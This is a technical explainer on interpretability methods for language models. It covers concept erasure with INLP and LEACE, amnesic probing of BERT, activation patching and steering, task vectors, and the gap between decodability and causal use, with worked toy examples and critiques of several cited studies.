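### What counts as using information

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a model's hidden states represent a property in a given task:

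1. Information: the hidden states carry information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses this information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: a hidden state can, at least in principle, get the property wrong for a particular input.

Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, matches each condition to an experiment. A successful probe is evidence for the first condition. Evidence for the second is that the model does worse after an edit that reduces the information, and evidence for the third is that it does better after an edit that shifts the states towards the true label. In one of Harding's invented examples, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, supposedly because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the hidden state to mark "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the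 sentence.

Harding describes the conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. The third, misrepresentation, is controversial. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has a nearly identical first condition and a similar second one, but leaves out the third. The second condition matters most for deciding whether a model uses the information behind a cluster plot.

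To show that a model uses a piece of information, a researcher should check that removing it causes errors that fit its loss. A drop in performance is not enough, since almost any damage to the hidden states can cause one. Suppose a researcher erases the topic from a model's hidden states and the model then fails at "17 + 25 =". If it splits its probability between a number and a word like "positive", the error fits the loss of the topic. If it assigns high probability to 43, the edit has probably damaged something else.

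Redundant information makes the second condition harder to test. Suppose a model stores the topic in two variables, a and b. Both are +1 for arithmetic and −1 for sentiment, and the model answers with a number if a + b is positive and with a sentiment word if it is negative. Setting only one of them to 0 changes no answers, because the other still has the right sign. A researcher who tried only these two edits would conclude that the model uses neither variable, even though a + b alone determines the type of answer. Setting both to 0 leaves the model with no basis for choosing between a number and a sentiment word.

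Barez and colleagues therefore warn that unchanged performance after erasure does not show that the information is unused. The test has to remove the property from every place where later steps could use it. Comparing the model's scores as well as its answers also helps. In this example, erasing one copy lowers the sum from 2 to 1, a sign that the model uses the information even though its answer stays the same.

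### Erasing a property step by step

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) uses linear probes to find the directions that carry a property, and then removes them:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Take the probe's weights w and remove the part of each hidden state h that lies along them:

   h̃ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

3. Train a new probe on the edited states and remove its direction too.
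4. Stop when a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label.

After step 2, w·h̃ is 0 for every text, so the old probe predicts the same label for all of them. If the property has more than two labels, the probe has one set of weights per label, and each round removes the directions of all these sets.

An example with two coordinates shows why the method needs several rounds. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. Its hidden states lie near (0, 0) when the right answer is no and near (6, 1) when it is yes, with random noise of about 0.1 in each coordinate. The model multiplies the second coordinate by 10, does not use the first, and answers yes if the result is above 5.

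| Edit | Centres of the two groups | Distance between groups | Average scores | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) and (6, 1) | 6.1 | 0 and 10 | 100% |
| Set the first coordinate to 0 | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0 and 10 | 100% |
| Set the second coordinate to 0 | (0, 0) and (6, 0) | 6 | 0 and 0 | 50% |

A plot of these states shows two distant clusters, and the first coordinate accounts for 36/37, or about 97%, of the squared distance between them. Erasing the first coordinate removes most of the gap but changes none of the model's answers. If we erase the second coordinate instead, the plot hardly changes, but the model answers no to every question.

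A probe can classify these states perfectly from the first coordinate alone, so the first round of INLP may remove only that coordinate. Someone who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the difference between yes and no. The groups are still 1 apart, ten times the noise, so a second probe finds the remaining difference. Once the second round removes it, the model no longer answers correctly. This shows that the model uses the yes-or-no information, but not that it uses the wide gap in the plot. To support a claim about the gap, a researcher has to erase only the directions that produce it.

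The last row of the table also shows that setting the second coordinate to 0 replaces the information with a "no", because 0 is its normal value when the answer is no. Using the average of 0.5 instead gives every text a score of exactly 5, halfway between the usual scores for no and yes, so the edited texts no longer match either group. (The model still answers no to everything, because 5 is not above the threshold.) But no ordinary text gives a second coordinate of 0.5, and in a deep model, such an unusual state might affect later layers in ways unrelated to the erased property.

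The usual control is to remove the same number of random directions and measure the damage. This control is only partial, because removing the same number of directions can change the state by different amounts. If the two coordinates were part of a 768-dimensional state with the same noise in every coordinate, removing the first coordinate would move a "yes" state by 6, while removing a random direction would typically move it by about 0.2. A stricter control would move the states the same distance in random directions.

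### Erasing in one step

INLP can take many rounds and remove hundreds of directions. LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, does the job with a single formula. It relies on the same fact that undermined the subtraction test on reasoning benchmarks: if the hidden states for every label have the same average, no linear probe can fit the labels better than one that ignores the hidden states. For two labels, the edit is

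h̃ = h − [u·(h − μ) / (u·δ)] δ, with u = Σ⁻¹δ

μ is the average of the hidden states, δ is the difference between the two labels' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the dimensions vary together. The fraction measures how far a state lies towards one label, and the formula moves the state back along δ by that amount. The two labels' averages differ by δ before the edit and by δ − [u·δ / (u·δ)] δ = 0 afterwards. LEACE moves the hidden states by the smallest average squared distance of any linear edit that achieves this.

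In the yes-or-no example, the noise is the same in both coordinates, so u points in the same direction as δ = (6, 1). LEACE moves the centres of both groups to the overall average, (3, 0.5), in one step. It leaves most of the second coordinate's noise in place, so the scores fall randomly just above or just below 5, and the model is as likely to answer yes as no.

With K labels, LEACE removes at most K − 1 directions, so it removes less unrelated information than INLP. However, it guarantees only that linear probes can't recover the property. An MLP probe or the model's later layers might still recover it from the edited states, because both are nonlinear.

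### Erasing linguistic properties from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT needs to predict words. They erased six properties, one at a time, from the final hidden state of each word, and BERT then predicted the word from the edited state. In the first set of tests, the input included the word itself, so BERT was right about 94% of the time before any edit.

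| Erased property | Probe accuracy before erasure | Most common label | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
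| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues count a result as evidence of use only if erasing the property harms BERT's predictions more than removing the same number of random directions. They conclude that grammatical relations, parts of speech and named entities are important for word prediction. Phrase boundaries are easy to decode, but erasing them slightly improved accuracy, so BERT doesn't seem to need them at this stage.

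The evidence is strong for parts of speech, where erasure lowered accuracy by 28 to 44 points more than the random control did, but much weaker for grammatical relations. INLP removed 738 of the 768 directions to erase grammatical relations, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful. When the researchers hid the words from BERT and repeated the test, accuracy was 4.67% after either kind of removal. By their own rule, that result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. LEACE would have removed at most 40 directions for the 41 relation labels, so it could have been a more informative test.

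Hiding the words also changed the result for phrase boundaries. Erasing information about where phrases end reduced accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while erasing random directions reduced it to 57.3%. BERT may use phrase boundaries a little when it has to guess a word from context. A finding that a model doesn't use a property therefore applies only to the task and layer tested.

The errors fit the information that was removed. When the words were hidden from BERT, erasing information about the 12 parts of speech cut its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4% and on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%. Accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. After the erasure, BERT sometimes replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the erasure and 3,982 times afterwards. General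 damage to the model would be unlikely to produce such a specific confusion between word types.

Elazar and colleagues also report that a property's probe accuracy doesn't correlate with its importance for word prediction. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the loss in word accuracy is about −0.09. But the raw losses depend heavily on how many directions INLP removed. Subtracting the loss caused by removing random directions raises the correlation to 0.58. With only six properties, neither figure is distinguishable from chance, so these results don't establish how probe accuracy and importance are related in general. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence, because it shows that a property can be highly decodable and still make no difference to the output.

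Ravichander and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2021 study. As Elazar and colleagues describe it, the finding was that models encoded linguistic properties even when their task didn't require those properties.

### Correlated properties and recovered information

Erasure can also remove more than the researcher intended. Kumar, Tan and Sharma argued in 2022 that probes are unreliable for removing a property because probes also rely on correlated properties. Klein's restaurant reviews show how this could produce a false result. In that example, T is the opinion of the service, N is the opinion of the food, and the probe's score is T + 0.6N. Suppose the hidden states hold T and N in two separate coordinates, each opinion is positive in half of the reviews, and the two agree in 90% of them.

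The first round of INLP removes the direction (1, 0.6) and leaves a mixture proportional to N − 0.6T. A new probe can still identify the opinion of the service from this mixture in 90% of reviews, mostly because N usually matches T. INLP therefore removes the mixture too, which leaves no information about either opinion. A model that relied only on the opinion of the food would now fail, and the researcher would conclude that it had been using the opinion of the service.

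Elazar and colleagues tested for this problem by restoring the erased property: they attached a short vector encoding the correct label to each edited state and retrained the prediction step. If the erasure removed only that property, accuracy should recover. It rose to 97.3% for the set of 12 parts of speech and 92.7% for the set of 45, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had removed other information too. These figures somewhat overstate the recovery, because attaching labels to unedited states also raised accuracy, by 3 to 4 points above the original 94%. Even full recovery doesn't rule out other losses, since retraining can compensate for them.

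A better solution is to fit the erasure on texts in which the two properties are uncorrelated. In the restaurant example, the average states for good and bad service would then differ only in T, and LEACE would leave N unchanged. Training probes for other properties before and after the edit can also show whether the edit damaged those properties.

The opposite problem is that the model may recover what the researcher erased. In another test, Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 parts of speech from earlier layers and trained new probes on the layers that followed. When the words were visible, erasing parts of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points. The later layers could have rebuilt the property from nonlinear traces in the edited states, or from BERT's special marker tokens, which the researchers didn't edit. Before treating an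 unchanged output as evidence that a model doesn't use a property, a researcher should check that the property is still missing in later layers. If it has returned, she can erase it at every layer.

### Brackets with a known solution

Nobody knows exactly which properties BERT needs to predict English words, so it is hard to tell when an erasure test is wrong. The bracket sequences that Sharma and colleagues studied in 2026 avoid this problem because anyone can compute the correct solution. In the string ( [ { } ] ), the nesting depth after each bracket is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. To choose the right type of closing bracket, a model needs only the type of the most recent bracket that is still open.

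In the main experiments, the two-layer models had 64 numbers per hidden state. Their second layer put at least 98% of its attention on the matching opening bracket, compared with less than 2% if attention were spread evenly. The table shows how several edits changed accuracy (from 0 to 1) on pairs of brackets at least ten positions apart.

| Information | How well it could be decoded | Edit | Change in accuracy |
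|---|---|---|---|
| Nesting depth | Correlation of 0.67 | Erase the probe's direction | 0 |
| Distance between brackets | Correlation of 0.35 | Erase 2, 8 or 32 directions | 0, −0.02 or −0.46 |
| None in particular | – | Remove 2, 8 or 32 random directions | −0.20, −0.49 or −0.75 |
| Last unclosed bracket | Accuracy of 100% | Erase the probe's direction | Much smaller than −0.97 |
| Last unclosed bracket | Accuracy of 100% | Block attention to that bracket | −0.97 |

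Removing two directions that carried information about distance did not lower accuracy, while removing two random directions lowered it by 20 points on average. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the distance directions don't drive the models' predictions.

The models in the fourth row clearly use the last unclosed bracket, because blocking attention to it destroys their accuracy, yet erasing it from the hidden states had little effect. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the models use this information in the attention pattern, not in the hidden states. But attention copies information into the hidden state of the current token, and the model computes its next-token scores from that token's final state. The bracket type must therefore be in that state, and the edit probably left enough of it for the model to answer correctly. If the method can miss information that a model uses, its null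 result for depth is weaker evidence that the models don't use depth. Training a new probe after each edit would show whether the edit had removed the property.

The layer at which information is erased also matters. Sharma and colleagues trained their probes on states from the final layer and appear to have erased depth and distance there too. No attention step follows that layer, so the test couldn't detect whether the model had used depth or distance earlier to direct its attention.

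Their evidence that the model does use these directions for attention comes from removing the same kinds of directions from the queries and keys, the vectors that determine how much one token attends to another. Removing 8, 16 or 32 dimensions reduced attention to the correct bracket by 0.78, 0.82 and 0.89. However, they describe no random control for this test, and random edits were very harmful in the earlier test, so general damage to the model could explain part of the drop.

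Sharma and colleagues also found a backup route in a related experiment, in which four small models had to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. In three of them, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing. The fourth also received information about the subject through its first layer, and its accuracy collapsed only when the researchers blocked this attention in both layers.

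## Replacing or adding activations to see whether the output follows

Patching and steering allow a more specific test than erasure. A researcher changes the information in a hidden state to a different value, rather than removing it, and checks whether the output changes to match.

### How patching and steering work

Patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on a source text and save the hidden state of one token at one layer.
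2. Run the model on a target text up to the same layer.
3. Replace the hidden state of a chosen token with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and compare the output with those of the two unedited runs.

If the output moves towards that of the source text, the saved state carries information that later layers can use. The difference between the scores for two competing answers measures how far it moves. Suppose the source answer's score minus the target answer's score is +5 in the source run, −3 in the target run and +3 after the patch. The patch has then moved the output (3 + 3)/(5 + 3) = 75% of the way towards the source run.

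A hidden state carries many properties at once, so replacing all of it doesn't show which of them mattered. One solution is to use two texts that differ in only one property. Another is to replace only the part of the state that lies along one direction. For a direction v of length 1, a source state s and a target state t, the edited state is

t̃ = t + [v·(s − t)] v

Steering needs no source text. It adds a vector to the hidden states while the model runs:

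h̃ = h + αv

The direction v might be the difference between the average states of two groups or the weights of a probe, and α is the strength. A variant, h̃ = h + (T − v·h)v, sets the component along v to a fixed value T.

The choice of layer and token can hide an effect. After an early edit, attention in later layers may bring the original information back from other tokens, while a late edit may leave too few layers to act on the change. Researchers therefore often try every layer but, as with probes, they should choose the layer using separate prompts from those used for the final test.

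The strength of the steering also matters. A small step may change nothing, while a large one can push the state so far outside its normal range that the model repeats itself, refuses to answer or drifts off the subject. Measuring the model's performance on unrelated tasks and its perplexity on ordinary text helps detect such damage. Perplexity here means how badly the model predicts the text, not the t-SNE setting of the same name.

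The usual control is to add random directions of the same length at the same layer and token. If they change the output as much as the chosen direction does, the effect isn't specific to that direction. One random direction is not enough, and even the 20 used to test steering between reasoning types left little chance of a significant result.

### Task vectors

A language model given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" can answer "Yellow". The prompt doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer it from the examples, an ability called in-context learning. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) proposed in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that the model compresses the examples into a single hidden state, which they call a task vector, and then applies it to the last item.

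They first used LLaMA 7B to compute 50 of these vectors for each task, each from different examples, and plotted them with t-SNE. Every task formed its own cluster. They also measured the distances between the vectors and found that those for the same task were closer to each other than to those for other tasks, so the groups exist in the full space too. But the invented model with a topic marker would pass the same checks without using its marker.

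The patching test addresses this gap:

1. Give the model examples of a task, followed by an unrelated item such as "Plum →", and save the hidden state of the last arrow at a middle layer.
2. Give the model only "Corn →", with no examples, and replace the arrow's state at that layer with the saved one.
3. Check whether the model answers "Yellow".

The vector can't contain the answer, because the model computed the vector from a prompt with an unrelated item instead of "Corn". In the second run, the model has no access to the examples, so it has to get the task from the vector. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer using a separate set of prompts.

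They tested 18 tasks on seven models with between 2.8 and 30 billion parameters. The patched models kept around 80–90% of their normal accuracy, while the same models without examples or a patch reached only 10–20%. For LLaMA 7B, the results included:

| Task | No examples | No examples, patched vector | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 28% | 82% | 80% |
| Present to past tense | 2% | 74% | 92% |
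| Lowercase to uppercase | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| First item of a list | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 4% | 52% | 53% |
| Average of all 18 tasks | 13% | 76% | 84% |

One hidden state is therefore enough to convey most of these tasks. But the patched model had no examples to fall back on, so this test doesn't show how much the model relies on the vector when examples are available. Hendel and colleagues tested this by giving the model examples of one task and patching in the vector of another:

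| Task in the examples | Task of the patched vector | Accuracy on the examples' task, unpatched | Accuracy on the vector's task, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter (a → b) | Uppercase (a → A) | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Past tense (go → went) | Gerund (go → going) | 96% | 95% |

This test supports the claim that the model uses task information, since changing the information changes the answer in the way the new task predicts, even when the examples in the prompt contradict that task. General damage would not turn "went" into "going". The list result is weaker than the other two because LLaMA 7B gives the first item 87% of the time without any examples, so a patch that only disrupted the task in the examples could have produced the same answer. For uppercase letters and gerunds, the model scored 0% without examples, so the answers must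 come from the vector.

The t-SNE plot supports the smaller point that a task's vector depends little on the particular examples. The patching results would be just as convincing without the plot.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, combined a cluster plot with a patching test in a setting where they could calculate the correct prediction exactly. They trained two-layer models on sequences drawn from ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of a fixed set of Markov chains, tables that give the probability of each next symbol based on the current one. A model can predict well by working out which chain produced the sequence and using that chain's table.

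Gibson and colleagues found that some of the models do this by averaging over pairs of neighbouring symbols:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

Here, λ turns each pair of symbols into a vector, and φ is the task vector. The model combines φ with the current symbol to predict the next one. In a model trained on 64 chains, a t-SNE plot of the task vectors showed diffuse clouds early in training and a well-separated cluster for each chain later.

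When the researchers took φ from a sequence produced by chain B and patched it into a sequence produced by chain A, the model predicted according to chain B's table. For example, if the current symbol is 3, which chain A usually follows with 7 and chain B with 2, the patched model predicts 2. This test is stricter than checking a one-word answer, because the prediction has to match chain B's probability for each of the ten symbols.

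The clusters here match the information the model uses, but this may be less common in large language models. These small models had only one task and 64 numbers per hidden state, so they probably had little room for information the task didn't require.

Task vectors also don't form in every model. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on tasks such as linear regression, where the model infers a linear function from examples. Patching in a task vector gave an average squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions, but the models did somewhat better with the examples themselves. In deeper models, the task information seemed to spread across layers. The researchers found no evidence of task vectors in models trained on prompts with a separate token playing the role of the arrow in Hendel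 and colleagues' format. A failed patch at one token and layer is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information.

### Why the best separator can be bad at steering

The yes-or-no model from the erasure tests shows why a direction can separate two groups well but have little effect on the output. Its groups are centred at (0, 0) and (6, 1), and its score is ten times the second coordinate.

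The noise is the same in both coordinates, so the line between the groups' centres is the direction that best separates them. A step of length 1 along it is (6, 1)/√37 = (0.99, 0.16), which raises the score by 1.64.

| Direction | Distance between the groups along it | Change in score for a step of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best separator | 6.08 | 1.64 |
| First coordinate | 6 | 0 |
| Second coordinate | 1 | 10 |

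A probe's weights depend on how the hidden states vary, but the effect of a step depends on the later layers' weights, which are 0 and 10 here.

Even the best separator would easily beat a random control direction. If the two coordinates were part of a 768-dimensional state, a random step of length 1 would typically change the score by less than 0.4. Beating random directions shows that a direction has some effect, but another direction may have a much larger one.

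Comparing directions at equal length also puts the separator at a disadvantage. A step of 6.08, the length of the gap between the groups, raises the score by 10 and turns a typical "no" state into a typical "yes" state. Equal lengths are appropriate for finding an efficient way to control a model, but a test of whether the difference between two clusters affects the output should use a step as long as the gap between them.

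Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found a large mismatch of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model contradictory instructions in the developer's system prompt and the user's message, such as to answer in JSON (a data format) in one and in plain text in the other. The model usually followed the user. They then added various directions at layer 12 to make it follow the system prompt. They tested this on four pairs of conflicting instructions, with 768 responses per setting.

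| Direction added | Responses that followed the system prompt |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Best separator of the two outcomes | 15.6% |
| Probe for a single conflict, strength 5 | 11–26% |
| Average of the four probes, strength 5 | 39.5% |
| Average of the four probes, strength 7 | 53.0% |

The best separator was the vector u = Σ⁻¹δ from LEACE, where δ is the difference between averages and Σ is the covariance matrix. If the noise is independent across coordinates, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each coordinate's difference by its variance, so a coordinate with a tiny but very reliable difference gets a large weight.

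Suppose the yes-or-no model has a third coordinate that doesn't affect the score. It differs by 0.1 between the groups, and its noise is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the other two coordinates. The best separator's weights are then 6/0.01 = 600, 1/0.01 = 100 and 0.1/0.0001 = 1,000. A step of length 1 along the separator raises the score by 0.85, about half as much as before, and moves the third coordinate by 85 times its noise. Something similar could explain why the best separator in Llama had little effect on compliance but caused refusals and repetition.

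Different ways of separating the same groups can also give nearly unrelated directions. In a larger set of conflicts, Balp-Straffon and colleagues compared the plain difference between averages with Σ⁻¹δ. Their absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.022. Two random directions in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would average about 0.012.

The 53% figure calls for some caution. It excludes broken responses, which is reasonable, since one setting of another probe scored 27.6% before this correction even though 98.3% of its responses were repetition loops. But the automatic check wrongly accepted some responses. For example, it counted a future-tense response as present tense because it contained no past-tense verbs. Steering had little effect on two of the eight combinations of conflict and instruction order. The researchers describe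 no comparison with random directions, but the weak effect of the best separator is some evidence that not every edit at this layer raises compliance.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied what makes a direction effective. They measured how a small step v changes the total probability of words that express a concept, such as "cannot" for refusal. It is approximately

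change in probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

The matrix J converts a small step in the hidden state into changes in the next-token scores, and r is 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each word by its current probability.

The factor σ(Jv), which Shafran and Geva call capacity, measures how much the step changes the output. The factor σ(r), or responsiveness, depends only on the prompt. If the concept's words have a total probability of q, responsiveness equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% but only 0.03 when q is 0.1%. The correlation, or alignment, measures whether the step raises the scores of the right words.

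Across four models and 50 concepts, steering had 84% less effect when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, steering could suppress the concept. A steering test can therefore fail because the prompts leave the concept almost no chance of appearing. At steering strengths that kept the text fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to words that were already among the most likely 2.5%.

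Capacity was also concentrated in very few directions. Shafran and Geva estimated the effective number at 23 to 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of a hidden state's dimensions. They then trained probes that could use only the 128 most influential directions for each concept. Steering with these probes scored 17% (Llama 3.1 8B) to 118% (Gemma 2 9B) higher than steering with ordinary probes, on a measure that combines expression of the concept with fluency. Their median accuracy at detecting the concept was only slightly lower, at 90.4% compared with 93.8%.

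The two-coordinate model behaves the same way. A probe restricted to the second coordinate still separates the groups almost perfectly, but a step of length 1 changes the score by 10 instead of 1.64. In the real models, the difference between averages often steered about as well as the restricted probes, so the gain mostly shows how much weight ordinary probes put on directions with little influence.

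### Mismatches during training and between layers

A probe can also read a direction long before adding that direction has any measurable effect. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six sizes of the language model Pythia, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. At each point, Xun trained probes on four kinds of task, added each probe's direction to the hidden states and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose relative to competing answers. As a control, Xun used random directions of the same length.

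From step 1,000 onward, the probes in every model ranked a random positive example above a random negative one at least 99% of the time. Steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the correct answer less likely. It helped significantly only in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000.

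About two of the 48 results would cross Xun's threshold of two standard deviations by chance, so the five exceptions are not strong evidence of an effect. The largest effect in the study was 0.016. In the two largest models, the typical effect of a random direction was about 0.03, so the method could easily have missed small effects there.

The early null results are also less surprising than the high probe scores make them seem. At step 1,000, the 12-billion-parameter model's output hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so the direction had little behaviour to influence. The later results are more informative, because steering still had no clear effect at the end of training, when the same model's answer scores ranked examples correctly 91% of the time.

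Xun interprets the results as a lag, in which representations become readable before they become causal. But in most models they never became causal, so it is simpler to say that the probe's direction was readable throughout training and almost never affected the output. The models may have used the same information through other directions. A smaller replication with two sizes of another model, OLMo 2, gave similar but weaker results.

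The best layer for reading a feature with a probe can also differ from the best layer for changing the output. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied emotions such as joy in three omni-modal models, which process text, sound and images. They trained probes at every layer, then added an emotion direction at one layer at a time and used a separate classifier to measure how much of the emotion appeared in the model's text.

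| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for probing | Best layer for steering | Correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 | 20 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 | 0.36 |

Adding the joy direction at layer 27, Qwen's last layer (numbering starts at 0), raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.02, the same as adding a random direction. Adding it at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised the probability by 0.55. The 26-fold gap that Wang and colleagues describe therefore compares four layers with one. Adding the direction at layer 18 alone raised the probability by 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer.

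Probe accuracy may still be useful for choosing a layer. All the correlations are positive, so layers with better probes tended to be better for steering. In Qwen, the probes had reached 95% of their peak accuracy by layer 20, so the seven-layer gap between the peaks corresponds to a small difference in accuracy. The last layer is a special case because an edit there can change the scores for the next token, but there are no later layers for it to affect.

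The best steering layer for MiniCPM is also uncertain. Adding the joy direction at four layers had no significant effect in that model, so layer 19 may have scored highest mostly because of noise.

Wang and colleagues also measured the side effects of steering in Qwen. Steering towards joy at four layers hardly changed Qwen's accuracy on maths problems or another language model's fluency ratings, but it raised perplexity on ordinary text from 5.62 to 8.39.

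### Information that a model uses without clear clusters

Conversely, a hidden state can affect the output even though a probe finds little in it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives an example from a vision transformer, a model that divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The model was trained to count between one and ten black shapes. It bases its answer on an extra summary token that gathers information from the patches.

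In one test, Huang and Chang used an image of two objects and an image of only one of them. They took the hidden state of the shared object from the two-object image and patched it into the same place in the one-object image. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2. The reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1. The object looked the same in both images, so its state must have carried information about the rest of the image.

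Linear probes told a different story:

| Token | Layers | Count decodable by a linear probe | Effect of patching on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weakly | Changes it |
| Object | Final | Over 90% accuracy | None |
| Summary | Middle | Reaches about 90% accuracy | None |
| Summary | Final | High accuracy | Changes it |

The model's structure can explain most of the results in this table. Once attention has finished copying information into the summary token, the object tokens can no longer affect the answer, however much information they contain. In the middle layers, attention is probably still writing the count into the summary token, so it can undo a patch to that token. The failed patch therefore shows only that the edit didn't last, not that the model doesn't use the count in the summary token.

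The probes may have done poorly on object tokens in the middle layers because they had too little training data. The dataset had 750 training images, fewer than the 768 numbers in each hidden state. The probes also had to predict the exact count, while the model may have used something rougher. In another test, the source image had three objects and the target had one. Patching the shared object's state raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3, which suggests that the state indicated the presence of other objects but not a reliable total. A probe for "more than one object" might have detected this.

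Information can also be easy to overlook because it accounts for little of the variation between hidden states. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to compute several features of their inputs. Even when a network computed a simple and a complex feature equally well, the simple one typically accounted for much more of the variance in its hidden states.

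Suppose a model stores one feature as +5 or −5 in one coordinate and another as +1 or −1 in a second coordinate. The next layer multiplies the first by 1 and the second by 5, so both affect the output equally. But the first feature accounts for 25/26, or 96%, of their combined variance. If other properties vary by more than 1, a PCA plot may show two clear clusters for the first feature and none for the second. A researcher who relied on the plot would conclude that the model uses only the first feature.

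### Can an edit activate a pathway that the model doesn't use?

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) challenges the use of a successful edit as evidence that the model uses the information. It shows that patching along a direction can change the output as if the edit had changed a property, even though the unedited model doesn't use that direction to represent the property. The edit can instead activate a dormant pathway, one that could affect the output but normally stays inactive.

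Two coordinates are enough to construct an example. The first is +1 for arithmetic prompts and −1 for sentiment prompts, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for every prompt. The next layer multiplies the second coordinate by 10 and favours a number if the result is positive or a sentiment word if it is negative. The result is normally 0, so other parts of the model choose the type of answer.

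Now suppose a researcher patches along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, from an arithmetic prompt with state (1, 0) to a sentiment prompt with state (−1, 0). The difference between the states is (2, 0), and its component along v is √2, so the edited state is

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, so the next layer pushes the output towards a number. Patching the other way gives (0, −1) and pushes the output towards a sentiment word. The output follows the source prompt both times, and the researcher concludes that the model uses this direction to identify the task. But in the unedited model, the first coordinate has no effect and the second never varies.

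A random control is unlikely to expose the problem, because few random directions combine these two coordinates. The risk is greatest when an algorithm searches for the direction with the strongest effect, since the search can find such combinations. Makelov and colleagues report cases in real language models, both in identifying the right name in a sentence and in recalling facts. They also describe a case where patching along a direction gave a correct explanation.

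In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that the technical definition of an illusion is too broad, because intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it too. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

The first argument is somewhat persuasive. A model probably seldom stores a property in exactly the directions that later layers read, so most directions will include a part that has no effect. Finding such a part doesn't prove the explanation is wrong. But the reply doesn't remove the basic problem, because the conclusion about the model in the example would still be false even though the arithmetic is correct.

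Replacing the whole hidden state is one way to check. In the example, this turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0), which leaves the second coordinate at 0 and the output unchanged. Hendel and colleagues replaced whole states, so their task vectors are less open to the objection than a direction found by searching. The objection still partly applies, because the copied state enters a prompt that would not normally produce it. It applies more strongly to steering, which can create states that no text produces.

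A more direct check is to find the part of the direction that affects the output and measure it on ordinary, unedited texts. In the yes-or-no model, that part is the second coordinate, which is near 0 when the right answer is no and near 1 when it is yes, so the model uses it. In the dormant example, the part that affects the output is 0 for every prompt.

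## Applying the tests to clusters of true and false statements

Researchers have plotted, probed and edited the hidden states of true and false statements, so we can apply all the tests to the claim that a language model represents whether a statement is true and uses that information. "Truth" means two things in these studies. Some label whether a statement the model reads, such as "The city of Paris is in France", is true. Others label whether the model's own answer to a question is correct. A model could represent whether the statements it reads are true without representing whether its own answers are correct.

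### Clear groups for city facts, none for open-domain claims

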